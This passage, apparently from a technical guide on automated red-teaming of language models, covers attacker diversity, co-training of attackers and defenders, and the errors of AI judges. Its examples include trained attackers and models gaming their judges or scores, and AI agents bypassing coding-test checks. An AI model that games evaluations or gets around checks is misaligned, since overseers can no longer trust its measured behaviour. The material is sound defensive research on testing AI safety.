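| Co-trained target, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16%, 53% |

Halfway through training, the attacker facing a frozen target had lost half its variety, while the co-trained attacker had lost only a tenth. By the end they were almost level. Each row is a single run, and the co-trained run was unusually varied at the halfway point. The three co-trained runs from the first study scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, which brings the co-training average down to 0.76. Co-training probably delays the narrowing, but by less than the gap between 0.891 and 0.496 suggests.

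Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, partly because the attacker had learned less. When Tava compared the runs at moderate success rates instead of after equal numbers of updates, the attacker with the lower learning rate was less varied than the ordinary co-trained one.

The proposed cause is the success-only reward. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks on a goal were more alike than the full set of attacks on it. New attacks that most resembled a previous success also did 10 to 15 percentage points better than the rest. If each update makes such attacks more common, the next group starts out less varied, and later updates narrow it further. Near the end of the co-trained run, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

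This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test whether changing the reward stopped the narrowing, or measure whether the updates made particular attacks more likely. Some competing explanations look weaker. The narrowing occurred with a frozen target, so it doesn't require changes in the target, and randomly selecting attacks for each update barely affected their variety.

Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem at OpenAI. In early experiments with a single target, their attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different targets helped. They judge GPT-Red's attacks to be highly varied, but they base this on reading examples and report no measure comparable to Tava's.

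### Rewarding variety

If the reward causes the narrowing, the obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as success. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the NVIDIA researchers added a bonus for attacks that differed from a stored set written by the untrained model. In one set-up, success on familiar goals fell slightly, but success on new goals rose and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. When they added the bonus to the set-up that had performed best without it, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

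The researchers could not explain the collapse and did not have the computing power to try other weightings of the bonus. GRPO's scaling may have contributed. When every attack in a group fails, a reward based only on success leaves the attacker unchanged. Adding the bonus gives the failed attacks slightly different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into a full-sized update towards unusual attacks that do not work. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks would avoid this, but the attacker would again learn nothing from groups in which every attack fails.

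NVIDIA's bonus rewards attacks that differ from a fixed set of old ones, so an attacker could earn it by sending the same unusual message every time. Comparing each attack with others in the same group would prevent this.

Until a bonus proves reliable, trainers can measure variety at every update and save copies of the attacker during training. After eight updates, Tava's co-trained attacker had a retention of 1.1, meaning its attacks were slightly more varied than before training. For 92% of the goals, at least one of its eight attacks succeeded. After 24 updates that figure had reached 100%, but the attacker had lost almost half its original variety. The earlier copy was probably better for finding many different weaknesses.

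## Using a population of attackers and training both sides

Saved copies of an attacker are also useful for checking the target, because a target that learns to resist the newest attacks may forget how to resist older ones. This risk is greatest when both sides learn. If an attacker and a defender (a target that is being trained) train only against each other's latest version, each can keep beating the other without the defender becoming any safer.

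### How two learners go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Player A starts by always choosing rock. Player B trains against A and learns to always choose paper. A then trains against B and switches to scissors, B answers with rock, A with paper, and B with scissors. After the sixth round of training, A is back to always choosing rock. But whichever player had just trained won every game, so a chart of the results would look like steady success.

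The email assistant could go through a similar cycle. An attacker gets the meeting's location by posing as a colleague, and the developer trains the assistant to distrust such emails. The attacker switches to posing as a travel agent, and the developer trains the assistant on the new emails alone. If the assistant loses its earlier caution, posing as a colleague will work again.

Contests between attackers and defenders are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Real training is rarely a pure cycle, because a defender can also gain skills that help against every attacker. Testers can play the newest defender against all the earlier attackers to see whether it is improving overall or only cycling.

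### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular fixed opponent. Paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock. Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by using its best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let U(a, d) be the attacker's average payoff when it uses strategy a against defender d. Then

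exploitability(d) = max over a of U(a, d) − v,

where v = min over d′ of max over a of U(a, d′).

The number v is the value of the game, or what the best attacker would earn against the best possible defender. Strategies can be random mixtures. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because always playing paper against them wins half the games and loses a quarter. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

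Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a large AI system, because that would require searching every possible attack. Testers can instead measure the success rate of the strongest attacker they have found, which is a lower bound on the first term in the formula. The payoff also has to include usefulness, or an assistant that refused every request would have an exploitability of 0.

### Response oracles and leagues

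One way out of the circle is to keep old opponents and train against a mixture of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method, policy-space response oracles. An "oracle" here is a newly trained strategy that approximates a best response. With attackers and defenders as the two sides, the method works like this:

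1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each side, which gives each saved strategy a probability. One option is the Nash equilibrium of the game in the table.
4. Train a new attacker against frozen defenders drawn from the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against frozen attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture.
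5. Add both to the table, play the missing match-ups and return to step 3.

Suppose both sides in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so each side adds it. With only rock and paper, both sides should always choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once each side has all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can gain anything against it. The cycling stops, but only after the method has collected every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this is the worst case and that many games need far fewer strategies.

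Putting all the mixture's weight on the current opponent gives ordinary co-training, in which Lanctot and colleagues found that learners can overfit to each other. An equilibrium mixture can give some saved strategies zero probability, so the next learner gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every saved strategy a minimum probability. The table also takes more compute to fill as the populations grow. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 match-ups, and adding one more to each side requires another 21.

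AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, used a league instead. Vinyals and colleagues described it in 2019. The league is a growing collection of saved players, and its members train for different purposes:

- Main agents are the players the league exists to produce. They train against themselves and against saved players, meeting the ones they struggle to beat more often.
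- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. They don't need to play well against anyone else.
- League exploiters train against the whole league to find weaknesses that many of its members share.

The training program periodically saves a frozen copy of each player in the league. A main exploiter then goes back to its starting weights, which encourages it to find a new weakness instead of refining its attack on the old one. In the email example, the assistant would be the main agent. One attacker would train against only the assistant's newest version, and another against all the saved versions.

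### The Go program that lost to a weak player

Even a very strong player can have serious weaknesses, which makes training against many opponents more important. The standard example comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

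The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

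The second adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further repairs. One trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network. More search makes the program stronger, so the table gives the number of search steps it used per move:

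| Program | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training in turn | Last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
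| After nine rounds of training in turn | New adversary, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training in turn | New adversary, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | Ring adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

With a moderate amount of search, each new version of the program in the nine rounds usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so training was not just cycling through the same weaknesses. The program remained vulnerable because each new adversary found another variation on the ring. These variations look similar to people, but what the program learned from one did not carry over to the next. Training against a population of old attackers helps keep the program from forgetting how to beat them, but that population doesn't include attacks that nobody has found yet.

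The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the program searched 4,096 steps per move. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them, so finding new attacks was the bottleneck. Tseng and colleagues suggest next trying ways to find varied attacks that use less computation, and methods such as response oracles.

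A Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and few legal moves, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The result shows that a program with excellent average play can still have a serious weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are in other systems.

### Thirty opponents in a dogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, show how a team can use varied opponents in practice. Eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and lost the final to a program from Heron Systems.

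Lockheed Martin's program trained against thirty opponents as well as itself. It began with easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning often enough, the team added learned opponents, including earlier versions of the program, separately trained parts of it and imitations of rival teams' programs. After 100 matches against each, the training software used recent results to choose opponents, favouring those that were harder to beat. Each opponent's chance of selection stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%, which kept old opponents in training and stopped any single difficult one from dominating it.

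The team tracked results against each opponent separately, because an overall win rate could not show what the program was bad at. If one opponent often caused it to fly into the ground, for example, the program needed better low-altitude tactics.

To choose their final entry, Pope and colleagues played each candidate 100 times against each of three opponents and added up wins minus losses. The winning candidate scored 49, 36 and 49, totaling 134. A later version scored 47, 43 and 36, totaling 126. Chance could easily produce that 8-point difference, and if the team had judged each candidate by its worst match-up, the two would have tied at 36. The three test opponents were an early version of the program and two of its own parts, much like the opponents it had trained against. The tournament was a better test because other teams had built the opponents.

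### Co-training language models

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models since 2025. The simplest design uses one model for both sides. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrote a request as an attack and then answered it. A second model judged the result, and the training program immediately updated the shared weights. The attacker also won if the defender refused a harmless request, so the defender could not succeed by refusing everything.

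Liu and colleagues proved that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal is always available and scores zero. A defender that ever scored below zero could then do better by refusing, so it would not be at equilibrium. The proof does not guarantee safety in real training, because nobody can confirm that training has reached an equilibrium, and the judge can be wrong.

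The results are consistent with this caution. On one set of hostile prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. But attackers not used in training still succeeded. PAIR's success rate against the model fell from 22% to 11%, while that of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%.

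In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker and defender should be separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks is hard to make safe. They also reject a strictly zero-sum game, because it would reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker wins only if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

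Training the attacker as well as the defender helped more on some tests than on others. Paulus and colleagues compared this with training the attacker only to use the right format. After training, the defender failed on 8.5% of one set of hostile prompts when the attacker had also learned to attack, and on 16.6% when it had learned only the format. On another set, the rates were almost the same, at 4.7% and 5.1%.

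In tests by Paulus and colleagues, the failure rate also depended heavily on the attacker. The finished defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B, failed on 11.3% of goals when its own training attacker had ten tries at each. PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly less often, at 7.2% and 10.0%, but GCG succeeded on 25.3%. The researchers had deliberately left unreadable strings like GCG's out of training. A developer who tested only with the training attacker would have missed more than half of the failures GCG caused.

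*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge as well as an attacker and a defender, updating each in turn. The defender earns 1 for a safe and helpful reply, 0 for a simple refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply. The judge learns from labels decided by a vote among several other models. The largest attacker's success rate against one outside model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 22% to 68%. The largest defender's failure rate on a public set of jailbreaks fell from 31.5% to 4.6%.

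The attacker trains against several models, but the defender trains against only the newest attacker, which is the arrangement most likely to cause forgetting. Tan and colleagues tested the defender on benchmarks with fixed sets of prompts, which might not reveal whether an old attacker had started to work again.

Their tests of the attacker show why a population of targets is also useful. An attacker trained without the other two roles, and with no penalty for repetition, sent almost identical prompts. It succeeded 98% of the time against one model and less than 3% of the time against another. The attacker trained with the full method succeeded 85% of the time against the first model and 6.6% against the second. The narrower attacker would have looked better if both had been tested only on the first model.

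### Does keeping old opponents help?

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CoER* by training tool-using agents to resist prompt injections hidden in tool results. The attacker could plant several injections during one task and adapt each to how the agent had responded. In the full design, both sides trained against a mixture of current and saved opponents. Afterwards, the researchers ran saved attackers against two stronger models and trained the defender to imitate the runs in which those models finished the task safely.

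| Defender | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Co-trained against current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% |
| Co-trained against current and saved opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| Same, then trained on the stronger models' safe runs | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Using saved opponents lowered the adaptive success rate by about two percentage points, a modest gain that could partly reflect luck in training. The final step produced the largest drop, from 25.8% to 0.2%, but it also depended on the saved attackers, which created the situations in which the stronger models demonstrated what to do. The fixed attacks would have been misleading about the first four defenders. Three of them looked nearly safe because fixed attacks succeeded 5% of the time or less, but adaptive attacks still succeeded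 against them more than a quarter of the time.

The final 0.2% calls for the same caution as KataGo's early repairs. The adaptive attacker in this comparison changed its injections during each task, but its weights stayed fixed, so the figure does not measure how well an attacker would do after training against the finished defender. That would be the harder test in Zhang and colleagues' design, as in Go.

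### One defender, three scores

Suppose a developer has co-trained the email assistant and saved three attackers along the way. The newest assistant fails 2% of the time against the newest attacker, 5% against the previous one and 40% against the oldest. The developer could report any of three numbers:

| Method | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| Newest attacker only | 2% |
| Average of all three | about 16% |
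| Maximum of all three | 40% |

A training chart would show only the newest attacker's 2% success rate, but the assistant has probably forgotten a defence it once had. Anyone who knows the oldest attack, which may be the easiest to find in public, can get the location 40% of the time.

The average shows that something is wrong, but it depends on which attackers the developer saved. Adding seven more attackers that each succeed 2% of the time would lower the average from 16% to 6% without making the assistant any safer. An average is useful only when its weights represent something, such as each attacker's share of real attacks.

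The maximum is the best of the three for judging security, because a real attacker can choose the method that works. Adding weak attackers cannot lower it, but it is still only a lower bound on the worst case. When the tests are small, it can also overstate the best attacker's true success rate. If ten attackers each have a true success rate of 5% and make 100 attempts, the highest observed rate will be between 8% and 9% on average. Testers can correct for this by running the top-scoring attacker again on new goals and reporting the second result.

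The developer should publish all three rates and fix the old weakness by putting the oldest attacker back into the training mixture. After that, the attacker's success rate will probably fall, but it will no longer be independent evidence.

### Keeping some attackers out of training

An attacker used in training can't be used to certify the result, because training changes the defender until that attacker stops succeeding. The attacker's success rate falls whether the defender has fixed the underlying weakness or only learned to recognise that attacker's style. After nine rounds, the Go program beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary then won 81% of games against it, with the program still at above-human strength.

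Some attackers therefore have to stay out of training. A developer could divide them into three groups:

1. Training attackers, which the defender can meet as often as necessary.
2. Selection attackers, which the developer uses to choose between finished versions of the defender.
3. Certification attackers, which an independent team uses once, on the chosen version.

The second and third groups have to be separate because choosing the version that scores best on a test also makes its score on that test misleadingly good. Suppose ten versions of the assistant all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 goals. On average, the lowest measured failure rate will be between 5% and 6%. Retesting the chosen version with different attackers and goals would remove this bias.

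Held-out attackers also need to differ from the training attackers in more than their random starting point, because two attackers trained in the same way may favour the same few attacks. They might use another base model, another search method or goals that the defender has not practised against. Pooling several models also helps because they miss different attacks. Tseng and colleagues started one of their new adversaries from an early copy of the ring adversary to encourage variety, but it still found another version of the ring. That version was different enough to beat the program, but the test could have missed other kinds of weakness.

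The certification team should freeze the finished defender and then let its attackers adapt to it, if possible by training new ones, because a fixed set of held-back attacks has the same weakness as a static test. The team should set the attackers' computation budget beforehand and report it with the result, since the separately trained Go adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the Go program. If the attackers fail, the developer learns that breaking the defender takes more computation than the budget allowed, at least with those methods. If they succeed and the developer trains on their attacks, the next version needs a new certification group.

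## Checking the judge and the attacker before trusting the result

Even a certification test with fresh attackers can give a misleading result. The judge may score failed attacks as successes or miss successful ones, and the attackers may fail only because they are weak. Testers can measure both problems before they report a result.

### False successes and missed successes

A false positive is a failed attack that the judge scores as a success, and a false negative is a successful attack that it scores as a failure. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on the email assistant, and 70 obtain the meeting's location. The judge detects 90% of real successes, so it finds 63 and misses 7. Its false-positive rate is 4%, so it scores about 37 of the 930 failures as successes. The testers see about 100 successes, a rate of 10%, but more than a third of them are false.

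Testers who know the judge's error rates can work backwards. If p is the observed rate, f the false-positive rate and d the detection rate, the true rate is

θ = (p − f) / (d − f) = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.07.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI judges. It adds a confidence interval because testers have to estimate d and f from human-labelled attacks. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 1% to 11%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about f, since nearly all the attacks fail. Under the paper's allocation rule, people would label about six failures for every success.

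False positives distort results most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scorers that look for particular words detect about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of failures as successes. If 5% of attacks really succeed, about six in seven reported successes are false.

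The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 responses. The human labelers considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The published error rates imply that a purpose-built classifier would label 53% as harmful, while three small general-purpose language models would label 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the general-purpose models, so better wording might have made them more accurate.

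The choice of judge can also change how targets rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a test in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This is safe only if the testers measure precision on the same target, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. Gao's classifier had 84% precision on a set in which almost half the responses were harmful. Its false-positive rate was about 16%, so against a target that fails 5% of the time, only about a quarter of its reported successes would be real.

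The error rates also vary between targets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked exam answers. For one judge, d − f was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. A value as small as 0.09 makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by it. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores, he wrong model ranked higher with high confidence. Testers who compare two targets should therefore label a sample from each.

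### Attackers that exploit the judge

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often in the test as it did on the labelled sample. An attacker that keeps whatever scores well violates this assumption, because it selects the cases the judge gets wrong.

Suppose the email assistant never reveals the location, and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts at each goal. With a false-positive rate of 4% per attempt, the judge will report at least one success for 56% of the goals (1 − 0.96²⁰). A tester who puts 56% into the formula will get a "true" rate of 60%, when the real rate is zero. Using the false-positive rate per goal would fix this, but only while the rate per attempt stays at 4%, and an attacker that learns what fools the judge will raise that rate.

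*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found that judge errors inflated the measured success of best-of-N, an attack that makes thousands of slightly altered attempts and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after correction for the judge's precision. The judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of attacks. That sample left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, because people had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would do better across all responses, but an attacker searching for high scores produces more of the responses that are hard to judge.

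Nasr and colleagues saw a trained attacker exploit the way it was scored. It was attacking StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and its score depended on how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetition. The higher score was not evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers concluded that automated raters can be unreliable, and checked all their attacks by hand.

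Testers can partly predict which flaw an attacker will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with another model as the only judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before the main training, the researchers taught the model to occasionally produce 14 such patterns. They then calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying the share of answers that used it by the judge's false-positive rate for it.

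In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. On hard problems, the model exploited a 98% accurate judge in all three runs, but a related 93% accurate judge in only one of three.

Exploitation never occurred on easy problems. On hard ones, a false success was often the only reward in its group, so it had a large effect on training. The same is probably true for an attacker facing a strong target. Before training the attacker, testers could sample a few thousand of its attacks, look for recurring patterns that fool the judge, and fix the pattern with the highest exposure first.

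Judges also make mistakes that the attacker has not learned to cause. Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against the filters around a financial chatbot (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, 2026). They picked out 274 reported successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong goal. One of the researchers reviewed these cases and confirmed that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Because the researchers selected suspicious cases, the figure doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

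An attack can also be invalid before it reaches the target. In one of the bank's tests, the attacker had to get a particular phone number or other personal detail past a detector. If the attacker changed a digit or left the number out, the detector had not missed anything. The bank's system checks that the required detail is present before crediting the attacker. When the target returns nothing or the judge's score is unreadable, the system records no success and leaves the attempt out of training.

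### Lessons from wargame umpires

Wargame umpires have long had to decide outcomes with no correct answer to check against. In the 1820s they used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how the choice between rules and judgement affects AI judges, using 378 scripted actions from nine games. For each action, a rulebook or a judge set the difficulty, and a die roll determined whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so any change in an outcome came from the judging.

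| Who set the difficulty | Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again |
|---|---|
| Rulebook alone | None |
| Rulebook, with adjustments by an AI judge | 3–6% |
| AI judge alone | 14–16% |

A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most changes cancelled out. In an attack test, the success rate could likewise look stable while the list of broken goals, which developers need for repairs, changes from one run to the next.

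Epstein also counted how many rulings each conclusion of the exercise depended on. One conclusion depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed every time a judge ruled again. Another depended on 190 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed in only one of the four repeats, by one game.

These results concern consistency, since nobody knows which rulings were correct. A rulebook always gives the same answer, even when it is wrong. The test used a wargame from Epstein's own organisation, so attack tests might give different figures. Still, running a judge twice is an easy check. Epstein recommends reporting how often the judge's repeated rulings differ, how much freedom it has, its exact software set-up, and how many rulings support each conclusion. Epstein also suggests using fixed rules for everything a program can check and stating how much of the final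 score depends on the judge.

### Better evidence of success

For the email assistant, a program can search the mail log for the meeting's location instead of asking a model whether the attack worked. Testers should give the meeting an invented venue name that appears nowhere else, so that the attacker can't guess it. The search could still miss a leak that is encoded or incomplete.

Programs used as judges can also make mistakes. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to rule on appeals. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists several coding tests whose checks AI agents have bypassed, in one case by exploiting a project's version history. The attacker should therefore be unable to alter the log or the program that reads it.

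Testers can also train the attacker against a decoy that cannot fail, such as an assistant whose calendar is empty, so that every reported success is false. If the reported success rate still rises during training, the attacker is learning to exploit the judge. The decoy's rate should not replace f in the correction, because an attacker that has no real successes to learn from has a stronger incentive to exploit the judge.

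When only a model can judge the result, a judge that wasn't used in training should score the final attacks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this and also had people check the scores. A success rate that rises under the training judge but not under the new one is a warning sign. Using several questions in the reward may also help. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an attacker rewarded by a single detector exploited its reward more often than attackers rewarded using varied questions from a language model.

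Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the same weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

People therefore need to review a sample of the judge's verdicts. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers labelled 600 attempts by hand and agreed with the automated judges on 89% of them. They then relabelled every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. Agreement alone can be misleading. If only 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack "failed" will agree with people 95% of the time.

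Reviewers should therefore sample reported successes and reported failures separately. If they check 50 randomly chosen successes and all are real, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the reported successes are false. Missed successes are harder to find. In the opening example, only 7 of the 900 reported failures were successes, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on near misses, such as replies in which the assistant opened the calendar. They also need to read each reply to the end, because harmful responses that began with a refusal twice misled a human labeller in Gao's study.

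### Planted weaknesses

Even with a reliable judge, a low success rate can mean either a strong target or a weak attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that finding no risks does not mean risks are low, especially when the testers had limited access or resources.

Testers can tell the difference by planting weaknesses in a copy of the target and counting how many the attacker finds. For the email assistant, they might turn the filter off for one language or add an instruction to trust any email that mentions an audit. Someone who knows about each weakness should first confirm that it works. The attacker and the people running it should not know what the testers planted.

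If the attacker finds 14 of 20 planted weaknesses, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. Suppose it also finds seven weaknesses that nobody planted. If it is equally good at finding both kinds, the target had about 10 unplanted weaknesses (7 / 0.70), or between 8 and 15 given the interval for the detection rate.

Planted weaknesses are often easier to find than real ones, because testers tend to plant the kinds they already know. When they are, the detection rate is too high and the estimate of remaining weaknesses is too low. Testers should vary the difficulty and report the results by type. For example, the 14 found might include all ten that needed a single email but only four of the ten that needed several.

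Lyu and colleagues checked their experiment by building a judge with a planted flaw: it accepted every answer in the wrong format. The model began exploiting the flaw after about 300 accepted answers. Training against other judges produced no exploitation, and the planted flaw gave them more reason to think their method could have revealed it.

### Estimating what both attackers missed

Two attackers can provide an estimate without any planted weaknesses. Suppose one finds 30 flaws and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. Together they have found 42 different flaws (30 + 24 − 12). The second attacker found 12 of the 30 flaws known to the first, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is

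N ≈ (30 × 24) / 12 = 60,

which leaves about 18 that neither attacker found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that a flaw found by one attacker is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is usually false because some flaws are easy for any attacker to find. The two sets of flaws then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose the target has 20 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. One attacker finds 15 easy and 15 hard flaws, and the other finds 14 easy and 10 hard ones. If they choose independently within each group, about 12 flaws will overlap on average. The testers will then estimate 60 flaws when there are 120.

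The estimate can also be too high if the attackers find too few of the same flaws, for example because one specialises in long conversations and the other in hidden instructions. Counting two wordings of the same attack as separate flaws also raises the estimate. Even if the attackers were fully independent, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 48 to 84 in the original example.

Attackers with the same base model or training method tend to find the same flaws, so for them the estimate of 60 is best read as a rough minimum. Testers can check the method on planted weaknesses, because they know the true total. If two attackers find 14 and 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, with 11 in common, the formula gives about 15, which suggests that it is underestimating the real flaws too.

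### Undefended targets and budget curves

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the equipment works. For an attacker, the simplest one is to attack the same target without its defences. In the human competition's travel scenario, nobody successfully attacked either of two versions of GPT-5, with or without a filter called Protect AI, so the results provide no evidence that the filter helped.

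A partial success rate also needs to be compared with the attack's success rate against the undefended model. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with a defence called Spotlighting, which marks trusted text. It succeeded 75% of the time without the defence, so about half of its failures against the defended model would probably have occurred without Spotlighting. The benchmark's own fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even undefended, so it cannot be used to measure any defence on that model.

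Breaking an undefended target may show little about an attacker's strength, because the attacker could still be too weak to break the defended one. Testers can add controls of intermediate difficulty, such as last year's version or a filter with a known flaw.

A budget curve, which plots success against the number of attempts, can show whether the attacker was still improving. If the attacker reaches 12, 19, 27 and 34 of 100 goals within 10, 20, 40 and 80 attempts, each doubling adds about seven goals, so a larger budget would probably have produced more. If the figures are 12, 25, 31 and 31, the attacker has stopped improving, at least within this budget.

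A flat curve doesn't prove that the target has no more weaknesses, since people succeeded in scenarios where the search attack by Nasr and colleagues had failed. Progress can also resume suddenly. Nasr and colleagues also trained an attacker, which at first failed against Data Sentinel, a defence that tests incoming text with a hidden key. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. Testers who stopped before then would have called the defence strong.

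When a curve flattens, testers can restart the attacker several times, give it a stronger model or tell it more about the defence. If it then reaches new goals, the earlier limit came from the attacker. A rising curve also needs checking, because false positives accumulate with every attempt.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Success rises while the attacks become short or repetitive | The attacker has found a flaw in the judge |
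| Many reported successes are refusals | The judge reacts to words quoted from the request |
| Nearly every attack succeeds for a short period | The target is down, or a broken filter lets everything through |
| The target misbehaves, but not in the way the attacker intended | The judge credits the wrong goal |
| The training judge reports progress and a new judge does not | The attacker has learned the training judge's mistakes |
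| The corrected success rate is below zero | Chance, or a false-positive rate measured on different material |
| The same attacks get different verdicts on a second run | The judge has too much freedom, or its instructions are vague |
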